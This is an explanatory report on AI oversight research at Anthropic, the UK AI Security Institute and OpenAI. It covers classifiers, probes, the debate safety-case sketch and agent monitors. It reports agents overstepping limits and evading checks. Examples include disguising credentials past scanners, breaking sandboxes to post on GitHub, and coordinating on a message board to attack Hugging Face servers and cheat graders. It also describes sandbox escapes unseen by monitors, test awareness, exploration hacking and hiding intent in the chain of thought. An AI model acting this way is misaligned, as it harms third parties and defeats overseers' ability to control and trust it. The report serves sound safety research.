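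They also mixed mathematics with political opinions, which have no agreed right answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and unsure about the opinions, but the methods were about equally confident on both. According to *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, the team's March 2026 summary, one method marked every liberal opinion as correct.

The two "hopes" were to pool many probes, in case some had found the right concept, and to combine unlabelled hard questions with labelled easy ones. Both helped in some cases, but neither was reliable. The tests used a method related to ICM that requires less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy in earlier work. They did not include ICM, fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods. They therefore don't overturn Wen and colleagues' results, but give good reason to doubt that those results would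 hold on messier data.

Canavan and colleagues worry most about failures that nobody notices, because these methods, like weak-to-strong supervision, are meant for tasks without known answers. If a company used one to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways people would miss, a faulty detector could seem to work until it failed badly.

### Researchers beside the staff who run the defences

In February 2025 Anthropic announced a Safeguards Research Team, led by Mrinank Sharma, with nine other members. The team works on monitoring for misuse by people and misalignment in the model. It also works on resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training, and on automated red teaming, in which software searches for weaknesses in the company's defences.

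The team works closely with Anthropic's wider Safeguards organisation, whose staff run the deployed protections and maintain the rules for users. The researchers learn quickly whether an idea works on real traffic, and the operational staff tell them which threats matter. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how versions of Claude act as classifiers, each checking for a particular kind of harm during a conversation. When a classifier detects harm, Anthropic can add instructions that steer Claude's reply, stop the reply, or warn or ban the account.

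Safeguards staff also report problems they find to the teams that train Claude, and those teams may update a reward model in response. Monitoring results can therefore influence training, a practice that Korbak and colleagues assess differently from Google DeepMind's researchers.

NDTV reported that Sharma announced his resignation on 9 February 2026, citing conflicts over values. It is unclear who leads the research team now. An undated Anthropic job advertisement, *Research Engineer, Safeguards Labs*, describes a new team with a similar role. Safeguards Labs is meant to have about three researchers for every software engineer. It tests ideas on past data and small portions of live traffic, then passes those that work to production teams. It is also unclear whether Safeguards Labs replaced Sharma's team or works alongside it.

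### Summaries of summaries

One of the research team's early projects dealt with harm that cannot be detected from a single conversation. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website might come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with thousands of fake clicks, and a classifier that evaluates one request at a time cannot distinguish the two.

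Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, describe a monitor that works in stages:

1. A model condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), into a few hundred. The summary records what the user wanted and what happened as a result.
2. A model reads up to hundreds of these summaries, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern, with references to typical interactions.
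3. It assigns the pattern to a level of harm, using written definitions and examples.
4. People review the worrying reports and check them against the original interactions.

The model also has instructions to report obvious harm that the definitions don't cover, which is how the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives.

Staff compared the first-stage summaries with the original interactions and rated 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough for judging harm. The second stage is harder to assess because reviewers began with the report on a user and opened the original interactions only if the report suggested a violation. This procedure exposes false alarms well but could miss a harmful user whose report looked innocent. Sumers and colleagues measured how well the harm levels matched the reviewers' judgements but did not publish the figures.

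Apart from activity by known testers, the worst behaviour the monitor found was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces. By August 2025 Anthropic was also using the method to look for harmful cyber activity.

### Reusing the model's own computation

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, introduced in early 2025, are separate models trained on synthetic examples based on written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Monitoring every conversation with a second model is expensive. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to filter the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, adds about 25% to the cost of running Sonnet. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried to reduce this cost by reusing computation that the main model already performs.

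They tried training probes on the model's internal activations and, separately, retraining a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier that shares all the earlier layers with the original.

A probe that averages activity over a whole prompt can miss one dangerous sentence in a long document. The researchers therefore tested a probe that scores each token from 0 to 1 and keeps a running average:

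new average = 0.5 × current score + 0.5 × previous average

The final score is the highest value the average reaches. Two consecutive tokens that score 1 in an otherwise harmless prompt produce a peak of 0.75, however long the prompt is.

The researchers trained the classifiers on about 70,000 prompts, half of them requests for help with biological weapons. They then compared how many unseen harmful prompts each one caught at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 10%.

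| Method | Extra computation, as a share of the main model's | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on average activity | 0.1% | Worse than a separate classifier costing 0.6% |
| Probe with a running average | 0.1% | Between separate classifiers costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question about harm | 3% | Similar to the running-average probe |
| Retrained last layer | 4.25% | Similar to a separate classifier costing 25% |

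The figures of 0.1% and 4.25% are illustrative because the real overhead depends on model details that Anthropic keeps confidential, so the ranking is more informative than the exact numbers.

A cheap classifier can also act as a first filter for an expensive one. The average cost is then

first-stage cost + f × second-stage cost

where f is the share of harmless prompts that go on to the second stage. If a probe costs 0.1% of the main model and passes 5% of harmless prompts to a classifier as large as the main model, the total is 5.1% instead of 100%. In the tests, the best combinations cut the cost more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. But the attackers whose prompts the researchers used had been trying to beat other classifiers. Someone who knew about the probe could aim at it directly, and a prompt that fooled the first stage would never reach the second.

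Anthropic tested a later design of its Constitutional Classifiers against attackers and deployed it. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this design with the first version, which had cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but increased compute use by 23.7% and made Claude refuse an additional 0.38% of harmless requests. In the new design, a probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a stronger stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. The probe and classifier make different mistakes, so combining them works better than using either alone.

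The new system adds about 1% to computing costs on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. In a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05% of harmless requests. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on 198,000 attempts to defeat it. They found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak, a single technique that works across many forbidden questions. This testing provides much stronger evidence than the earlier tests on fixed data because the testers were trying to beat the system itself.

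### Watching for misalignment

Most of these results concern harmful users. A misused model has no particular reason to hide its internal activity from a probe, but a misaligned model might have one. Anthropic's January 2025 research directions give reasons for and against using probes on misaligned models. A model's activations reflect its own reasoning and are hard for it to control, so a probe might catch sabotage that a weaker model reading the code would miss. However, developers have few real examples of sabotage to train on, and a probe trained on artificial examples may not detect real sabotage.

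Anthropic's monitoring for misalignment centres on its own use of Claude. Its *2025 pilot risk report* lists automatic monitoring of how staff use Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and monitoring of proposed changes to its software. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an expansion that followed incidents in test environments run by outside organisations. After-the-fact monitoring now covers most other internal use of Anthropic's most advanced agents. In May 2026 its alignment researchers released SLEIGHT-Bench, a collection of records written to exploit the blind spots of such monitors. Anthropic has published much more about what its misuse classifiers catch and their downsides than about how often its internal monitors would catch a misaligned agent.

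### Auditing a model before release

A third branch of the work is the alignment audit, in which investigators put a finished model through many situations to find out whether it has harmful tendencies or hidden aims. Audits come between oversight during training and monitoring during use.

Anthropic now relies on AI for much of this work. In July 2025 it reported that its auditing agents had uncovered hidden goals in test models, built safety evaluations and found worrying behaviour. In October it released Petri, a free tool in which AI agents create test environments for another model. Petri 2.0, released in January 2026, added 70 scenarios and changes meant to make the tests more realistic, since a model that detects a test may behave well only during the test.

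Researchers need models with known faults to measure how well an audit works. AuditBench, from March 2026, provides 56 language models with hidden behaviours planted by researchers, who can then count how many an auditor finds. Experts in a sandwiching experiment similarly check whether the non-experts succeeded. Planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that arise accidentally in ordinary training. In another test, Anthropic's audit methods caught models trained to sabotage the company openly, which are easier to catch than models that hide their sabotage.

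"Putting up Bumpers", which Anthropic's alignment researchers published in April 2025, argues for this branch. It argues that developers can solve the problem of catching and fixing misalignment even if nobody can solve alignment. At least one check has to succeed before serious harm occurs, and the developer then has to repair the fault. Ruling out misalignment would require the developer to know how a model would act in every situation.

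Several checks can be much stronger than one if they fail for different reasons. Suppose an audit, a probe and a monitor would each miss a certain misaligned model 30% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three miss it 2.7% of the time. If they all fail for the same reason, for example because the model can tell when people are watching, that figure stays at 30%. Retraining a model until the checks stop flagging it also risks hiding the fault from them without fixing it.

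Audit results also form part of Anthropic's argument that its models are safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites the pre-release assessment in its claims about sabotage risk, along with experience from earlier models and the incentives that training creates. Such assessments do not prevent every failure, and Anthropic has since examined four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems.

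### Work that Anthropic hoped others would do

The January 2025 list of research directions by members of the Alignment Science team treats oversight and monitoring separately. The scalable oversight section covers faulty training signals, AI help for supervisors, weak-to-strong and easy-to-hard generalisation, and ways to tell whether a model is being honest. Monitoring comes under AI control, because the list covers models that might cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped them. The Safeguards Research Team, which Anthropic announced a month later, views monitoring more broadly and includes ordinary misuse.

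Anthropic's current alignment page divides the work differently again, into "Alignment training" and "Evaluation and oversight". The second covers tests of a model's behaviour and the safety structures around the model, so "oversight" here is broader than scalable oversight.

The list also doesn't reliably show what Anthropic itself was working on, because Anthropic said it lacked the capacity to invest in many of the directions and hoped others would pursue them. One proposal was to flag inputs that a strong model understands but a weaker one does not, since the strong model's behaviour on those inputs might surprise its overseers. Anthropic knew of no work on this problem.

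Anthropic does some of this work through programmes for new researchers. The list included research combining weak-to-strong with easy-to-hard generalisation, with unsupervised methods as a possible aid. A year later, Canavan and colleagues tested a closely related combination through the fellows programme, which Anthropic had set up in December 2024 to develop new safety researchers. The Safeguards Research Team also works with the fellows and planned to run some of its projects through MATS.

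## The UK AI Security Institute and other government institutes

Like Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Team wants outsiders to work on its research problems, but it derives those problems from a single safety argument and helps run a fund that pays people to solve them. The institute's Model Transparency team studies whether AI systems are becoming harder to monitor.

### From a safety argument to a list of problems

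The Alignment Team starts from the idea of a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nobody can yet write a convincing one for an AI system that could do great harm by pursuing its own aims. The team therefore sketches what a developer would have to show, identifies missing evidence, and turns those gaps into defined problems for specialists.

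According to UK AISI's May 2025 agenda, the team works this way because researchers tend to pick problems that are elegant or easy to test, and may neglect others on which a whole safety argument depends. A sketch shows which problems the argument depends on and lets people work on them in parallel. For example, one gap is the lack of a way to find the situations in which a model would behave badly. Someone who studies the insides of neural networks can work on this without knowing anything about debate, while debate theorists can assume a solution and continue their own work. The team thinks that ten times as many theorists could work on alignment without running out of existing problems.

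The team chose to begin with honesty because many routes to large-scale harm involve deception, and people could ask an honest system whether a proposed plan was dangerous. It also looks for "asymptotic guarantees", which are proofs that training will produce a system with a stated property, given enough good human data, time and network capacity. The team thinks that tests on today's models are too weak as evidence about later ones, and that full mathematical verification of a network is probably too hard. But an asymptotic guarantee doesn't show how much data, time and capacity is enough, so a developer would also need evidence that a real training run had enough of each.

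### An AI researcher in a sealed datacentre

The team's first detailed sketch, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), concerns debate. Geoffrey Irving, lead author of the 2018 debate proposal and now the institute's chief scientist, helped write it. The sketch describes a hypothetical company that uses a slightly superhuman system for its own AI research. One copy of the system answers researchers' questions but cannot run code. Another copy, the agent, works in a datacentre with no outside connection. It receives a question, spends perhaps 12 hours on work that would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre.

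The danger in this scenario is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by inventing results. To prevent this, the company trains the agent through debate and continues that training while the agent is in use. Buhl and colleagues divide the argument for the agent's safety into four claims:

1. Training has taught the debaters to play the game about as well as anyone could.
2. Debaters who play that well give wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
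3. The share of wrong answers stays small while the agent is in use.
4. An agent with so few errors cannot cause unacceptable harm.

### Does training find the best strategies?

Playing well here means being close to a global equilibrium, a state in which neither debater could gain much by switching to any other strategy. A developer would need a proof that models with realistic computing power can reach such a state, and signs that further training has stopped bringing gains. It would also have to show that training had not settled on a worse pair of strategies that is stable only against small changes. Algorithms can quickly find equilibria in some simple games whose options fit in a table, but a debate between language models is far more complicated.

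Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a high-reward strategy so that training never reinforces it. A debating model might hold back a strong counter-argument to keep people from learning of it. To an observer, its progress would level off as if it had nothing left to learn.

The developer would therefore need an "exploration guarantee", evidence that the model is not passing up large rewards. Nobody knows how to provide one. One idea is to freeze one debater, Alice, and keep training the opponent, Bob. If Alice's reward hardly falls, Buhl and colleagues would count that as evidence that Alice had not been exploration hacking. Another idea is to sample many attempts from a trusted model and estimate how much reward further exploration should bring. Buhl and colleagues like the problem because researchers only have to measure forgone reward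 and don't have to define scheming, which is hard to do. That measurement is useful only if the reward is accurate.

### Does the best strategy give true answers?

People cannot check a superhuman system's answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with a hypothetical procedure they call M. M would write out every possible argument and counter-argument and ask a simulated human judge about each line of reasoning, which makes it far too large to run in practice. A debate follows only one line, but skilled debaters choose it by anticipating where the others would lead. Similarly, one game of Go is evidence of which player is better, although it leaves nearly all possible games unplayed. The developer must show that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers are mostly true.

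M could go wrong if its judges make systematic errors. The Alignment Team proposes assuming that people are wrong on some small, unknown share of questions. A debate protocol could then check whether errors on that share could reverse the answer and, if so, report uncertainty. The model that simulates the judges could also misrepresent them deliberately, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. Buhl and colleagues expect good human judgement to be among the hardest things for a developer to secure.

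Debaters can also exploit the structure of a branching argument. For example, a debater might use "safe" to mean "passed our tests" in one branch and "cannot cause harm" in another. Each branch may look sound to a judge who sees only that branch, but the conclusion doesn't follow. Cross-examination can expose the switch, but the newer protocol on which the sketch relies does not. The team hopes to combine the two methods.

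### A flaw that neither side can find

The newer protocol addresses obfuscated arguments, the main known reason debate might fail to match M. These are long arguments with a flaw that neither debater can locate, so under the older rules Bob can only guess which step to challenge. He did not have to guess in the 2018 example about prime numbers because he knew the true counts.

More computing power may not help Bob, because Alice may be able to construct a flawed argument quickly while the time Bob needs to find the flaw grows exponentially with the size of the problem. An honest debater would then lose to a dishonest one of equal ability, and training would reward obfuscation.

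Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published prover-estimator debate in 2025 to remove this advantage. Bob, the estimator, only has to give each step a probability, and Alice, the prover, has to find a probability to dispute. The debate then continues on the disputed step until it reaches something a person can judge.

The guarantee may require Bob to have more computing power than Alice, by a factor that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. In the version of the proof that the team described before publication, the guarantee also required an honest Alice to estimate probabilities accurately, because otherwise she would not know which of Bob's figures to dispute.

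The most restrictive condition is stability, which means that small changes in the probabilities of the steps must not change the conclusion. A chain of 100 necessary steps fails this test even if every step is true, because Bob's small doubts about each one would defeat an honest argument as easily as a dishonest one. Such doubts would barely change a conclusion supported by 90 of 100 separate measurements. The protocol gives no answer to an unstable question. Buhl and colleagues point out that this is safe, but it makes the method useless for such questions, and nobody has established how many questions in AI research are stable.

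The experimental evidence is also limited. The theory concerns debates that branch many levels deep, but most experiments used short exchanges, which could not show whether obfuscated arguments or instability would be common in practice.

### Is a small error rate safe enough?

The agent could still change once it meets real work. Under the sketch, the company would put every answer and action through debate and retrain the agent after every k decisions. This only makes sense if the agent cannot do much damage between two updates. Buhl and colleagues give a bound on the total loss, compared with a fully aligned system, that grows in proportion to

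ρk√T + ρε′T

Here ρ is the largest loss that one decision can cause, T is the number of decisions, and ε′ is the error rate that remains after debate training. The first part is the loss from adapting to new situations, and the second is the loss from errors that debate doesn't remove. Going from 10,000 decisions to a million multiplies the first part by 10 and the second by 100, so over a long deployment, lowering the error rate helps more than retraining more often.

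Buhl and colleagues argue that the remaining errors are tolerable by assuming that each one is as harmful as the agent could make it, then counting how many a successful sabotage would take. Suppose sabotage takes ten bad actions, and the agent performs 1,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1%. The agent would average one error per run and, if errors were independent, would make ten or more in roughly one run in ten million.

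A scheming model's errors may not be independent. An agent that behaved perfectly for 99 runs and took ten bad actions in the hundredth would have an error rate of 0.01%, well below the assumed 0.1%. The Alignment Team recognises that the worst case is a model that controls when it fails. Resetting the datacentre should make it harder for the agent to coordinate across runs. The company would also have a separately trained copy debate each finished paper several times, and would use the paper only if it passed every time. But copies of one model might coordinate without exchanging messages, and a paper can mislead readers without containing a false sentence.

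The argument doesn't cover settings where a single action could be catastrophic, because retraining afterwards would be too late. Buhl and colleagues hope a system confined to low-stakes work could still do the alignment research needed for more dangerous ones. They consider the argument weak with current techniques, and its main value so far is the list of problems it produced. One commenter on the team's agenda did not expect debate to work but still thought many of those problems were worth solving.

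### Paying outsiders to fill the gaps

The institute launched a global fund, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with more than £15 million. By comparison, Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, gave about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight work in the previous year, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

In February 2026 the fund announced its first 60 grants and a new total of £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The fund had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Reviewers shortlisted 101, and institute staff helped those applicants improve their plans before the final decision. The UK government says the recipients work in eight countries. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and dividing £27 million among 60 projects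 gives an average of £450,000.

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists backers including the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, two British public research funders, and philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also contribute, so companies whose models the institute tests pay for part of the research. OpenAI provided £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. Grantees can also get computing power and regular advice from the Alignment Team. This support addresses one of the main limits on the university debate studies.

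The projects draw on mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science, among other fields. UK AISI picked out three as examples:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
- The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI systems. One of their questions is what such a system should remember and what it should forget.
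- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training algorithm designed to reach different solutions with known probabilities. This bears on a gap in the debate sketch, which needs to know where training will settle.

The fund covers both aims that divide this field. According to UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, a project must help either to prevent AI systems that attempt dangerous actions from carrying them out, or to design systems that don't attempt them. Many of the suggested questions on the design side concern scalable oversight and debate. UK AISI says this mostly reflects what its teams and collaborators had already studied, and that it does not rank those topics above others.

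In February the institute said the next round would open in the summer of 2026. According to the fund's website, applications are now closed and a similar programme is unlikely this year, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Such a pause could slow a method that depends on outsiders working in parallel, because they need time and money to work on even a well-defined problem.

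### More than twenty ways for oversight to weaken

The Model Transparency team studies how long existing oversight methods will keep working. For the May 2026 report *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor and four colleagues interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, governments, non-profits and universities, and reviewed the research literature. They concluded that current methods largely work but rely on features of today's models that further development could remove.

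The team identified more than twenty routes by which this might happen. It rated how likely each was to arise before AI could fully automate AI research, and how badly it would damage the check concerned. The main kinds of evidence compare as follows:

| Evidence | What makes it useful now | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Models often reason in readable text | New designs could move the reasoning into internal states |
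| Actions | Some harmful actions are obvious from the record | Other harmful actions look like ordinary work |
| Tests before release | Models have had limited ability to game them | Models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour |
| Memories and messages | Systems store and exchange them as text | Future systems may store memories as numbers, or keep changing their parameters between sessions |
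| Internal activity | Simple probes already work in some products | More advanced methods are not yet reliable enough for wide safety-critical use |
| Training for honesty | Models can learn to report their own misbehaviour | The honesty may not carry over from training to real use |

The experts regarded the chain of thought as the most informative of these for monitoring. They disagreed about whether model designs that reason internally will replace it, and about whether a developer could rely solely on watching and blocking actions. They also disagreed about honeypots, which are staged opportunities for a model to misbehave. A model that does not misbehave in a honeypot may be well behaved, or may have detected the test.

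Taylor personally thinks oversight is currently "not great, not terrible". Researchers have more trouble catching problems that the model itself seems unaware of, such as a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. In the institute's own experiments, the hardest models to detect included ones built to underperform on purpose.

UK AISI warns that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely measure many of the features that oversight depends on. AISI has since begun to track these features when it tests models before release.

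### The December 2026 measurements

The results of that tracking came out on 2 December 2026. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the features are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises the findings, and a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures.

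One test measured how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. If a model can do a difficult task without written steps, a monitor may have no reasoning to read. The researchers gave models mathematics problems and rated the difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had solved problems that would take about six.

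An outside team reached a similar estimate with a broader set of tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time without written reasoning. The most likely range was 15 to 40 minutes, but Astra solved so much of the test set that 8 minutes to an hour was plausible. Earlier in 2026, the same researchers had expected models to reach about 30 minutes only by the end of the decade. These figures measure a capacity that could help a model hide, not a tendency to do so, and solving a mathematics problem is different from planning sabotage.

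The institute also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were explicitly told to omit the content, the test doesn't show how often they would omit something on their own. The institute had already found both changes in Astra when it reviewed the model for OpenAI. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, publicly described them as capabilities that could help the model avoid detection, according to The Stack.

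In another experiment, models tried to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor watched their commands but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm. The figure was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for an unidentified model code-named DERWENT, the newest that the institute tested.

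The 45% figure excludes the runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which made up 64% of the total. Across all runs, it escaped unnoticed about 16% of the time. The institute also tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The result therefore measures what the model could do if it tried, which is the right thing to measure for a safety argument that allows that the model may be misaligned. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

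Models also react to being watched. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. When a model makes such remarks, its good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence that it will behave well elsewhere. According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Argon is less monitorable than its earlier models.

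The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. But it sees no sign that the trend will reverse without intervention.

During a routine UK AISI test of hacking ability in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. *Updates on AISI's work* lists a follow-up investigation into why one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, pursued a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. The institute has since changed the security of its test environments.

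### Other governments mostly test

Other national institutes contribute to this field mainly by testing models and agreeing on how to test them. The American and British institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release in late 2024, and in 2026 they assessed the hacking ability of the Chinese model Kimi K3. The Australian institute has agreed with UK AISI to develop good practice in evaluation. Singapore and Canada belong to an international network of institutes that works on measurement, and a joint exercise in 2025 tested agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity risks.

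The exceptions are small by comparison. Canada and Australia help to pay for the Alignment Project. In October 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents override their operators' controls, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*. The agencies advise operators to attack their own control measures before relying on them, and to route any network access an agent needs through a gateway that the operators monitor.

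## OpenAI's monitoring of its own models and agents

OpenAI runs monitors on its own models every day during training, in tests and while its staff use them. The work began with a research result in March 2025. The company has since extended it in steps, usually after an agent did something that the existing monitors missed or did not cover.

### From an experiment to a daily check

OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes using one language model to read another's chain of thought and flag cheating. The monitored models often stated outright that they meant to cheat, so a monitor could catch them without anyone reading 10,000 lines of code. When the researchers penalised such thoughts, most of the cheating continued and the models learned to hide their intent. OpenAI recommended that developers avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought,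 so that monitors can still use it.

In March 2026 OpenAI described a monitor it had been running for five months on the coding agents its staff use. The monitor used GPT-5.4 Thinking, then the company's most powerful model, to review everything the agent had seen and done, including its chain of thought and its tool calls (the commands an agent sends to other software). The review took place after the agent had acted, and more serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes. Shorter delays could eventually allow checks before an agent acts, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand.

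By then the monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. IT Brief UK reported that it had reviewed tens of millions of trajectories, the step-by-step records of agents' work, over the five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many because OpenAI staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the top alert level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

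The monitor found agents that disguised commands to get them past other checks, called additional copies of themselves to avoid a restriction, or tried to upload files to the public internet. One agent that had received hundreds of identical requests for the time began replying with orders to delete a folder of login keys, which OpenAI attributed to confusion. Overall, OpenAI concluded that its models too readily worked around restrictions to finish a task, but it saw no sign that they had aims beyond the task.

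The monitor covered more than 99.9% of the traffic, and the remainder came mostly from custom or local set-ups. It is harder to know what the monitor missed in the traffic it covered. It flagged every case that employees had reported separately and others they had not noticed, but an agent skilled at hiding its behaviour would probably have escaped both the monitor and the employees. A researcher on the project argued that an agent would first have to plan such an evasion in its chain of thought, where the monitor could read it. This argument was reasonable in March but has weakened as newer models have gained more control over what they write in their chain of thought.

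A monitor as capable as the agent might also deliberately protect it. The same researcher accepted that OpenAI needed to measure this risk, and said it also ran other monitors, including older models, over each trajectory. He thought the strongest models were still best for the main monitor, because the agents' usual fault was focusing too much on completing the task.

### When each step looks harmless

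OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of the model that had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying, which exposed a weakness in checking actions one at a time.

In one test, staff told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. On another task, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model disguised the credential until the scanner no longer recognised it. In its comments to the user, the model openly explained what it was doing.

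OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that checks the whole trajectory for steps that together lead to an outcome the user would not approve. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent should continue. OpenAI also found that the model became worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, and trained it to retain them.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI ran the model again in a small set of situations where it had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than the old ones, and OpenAI judged every miss to be low severity. One miss was a command that would have stopped every process the agent had permission to stop if it had not timed out. The model didn't necessarily attempt the same misbehaviour each time, so the test gives only a rough idea of how much the monitor improved.

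OpenAI restored limited access and presented the episode as a success for gradual deployment. The blogger thezvi, in *openai shares some alignment problems*, agreed that the approach can work if a developer uses each failure to find the underlying problem, but warned that patching one symptom after another leads to trouble later. OpenAI published its account on 20 July and disclosed a much more serious failure the next day.

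### An evaluation without behaviour monitors

In early July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure hacking ability. It had switched off some of its product safeguards to see the most the models could do. The agents were supposed to work separately, in sandboxes with no internet access.

On 8 July, agents running on an unreleased research model got onto the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages. They also used this service as a message board to share discoveries and divide up work. Some identified Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, as a possible source of answers to the test. They broke in using flaws in the platform and Hugging Face users' login credentials that they had found exposed online. According to OpenAI's technical report, between 10 and 13 July the agents ran code on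 41 of the platform's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Greenblatt (2026), of Redwood Research, says that about 1,200 agents used the message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the break-in the next day. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company's chain-of-thought monitors had not been running on these evaluations. Until then, OpenAI had mainly monitored coding by staff, along with many of its frontier training runs. The 99.9% figure from March applied only to the coding traffic, not to evaluations in which agents had fewer safeguards and a reason to attack software.

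The missing monitors were only part of the problem, because people had already seen warning signs. An internal team noticed agents using the message board and the internet in late May. On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and the message board, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. After the agents' activity knocked out the package service on 4 July, OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed the tests. The leaders handling that response did not understand why the messages between agents mattered.

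Training also contributed to the behaviour. One agent, assigned to recreate a software package, exploited a flaw in the testing interface to copy the original and received a high reward. When OpenAI later reviewed the chains of thought from a training run that contributed to the research model, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common as training went on, as had serious cases of unauthorised communication. The rewards had been reinforcing conduct that OpenAI did not want, and nobody had acted on the evidence in the chains of thought during the run.

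Difficult tasks made matters worse. The 198 ExploitGym tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already obtained the required answer by cheating, but they carried on because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it.

OpenAI later tested how much its missing product safeguards might have helped. In preliminary experiments, agents attacked systems outside their task less than 1% as often when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers get. The product's automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records it checked.

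### Four stages, then a person

The system that OpenAI built up after July is the subject of OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), which appeared on 29 October. NDTV Profit and the Spanish-language Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) describe its four stages:

1. Activation probes screen the model's internal activity. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, at the price of many false alarms. It is still finding out whether they recognise unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also passes on a random 5% of the activity they clear.
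2. A reviewer model reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate a test.
3. An investigating agent examines the cases that the reviewer flags. It can read the agent's full history, check the purpose of an evaluation and run code in isolation. OpenAI uses one investigator to look for security incidents and another to look for behaviour worth studying.
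4. For sensitive work, a wider check compares the agent's records with network logs, other system data and past incidents, then decides whether to alert a person.

High-priority alerts usually reach security and training staff within 15 minutes, and some critical ones also pause the work automatically.

An example with invented numbers shows why the first check is one that uses little compute and is oversensitive. Suppose agents take a million turns a day and 100 of these involve serious misbehaviour. The probes catch 95 of the 100 but also flag 5% of the harmless turns. The reviewer catches 90% of the bad turns it sees and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. For the investigator, these figures are 95% and 2%.

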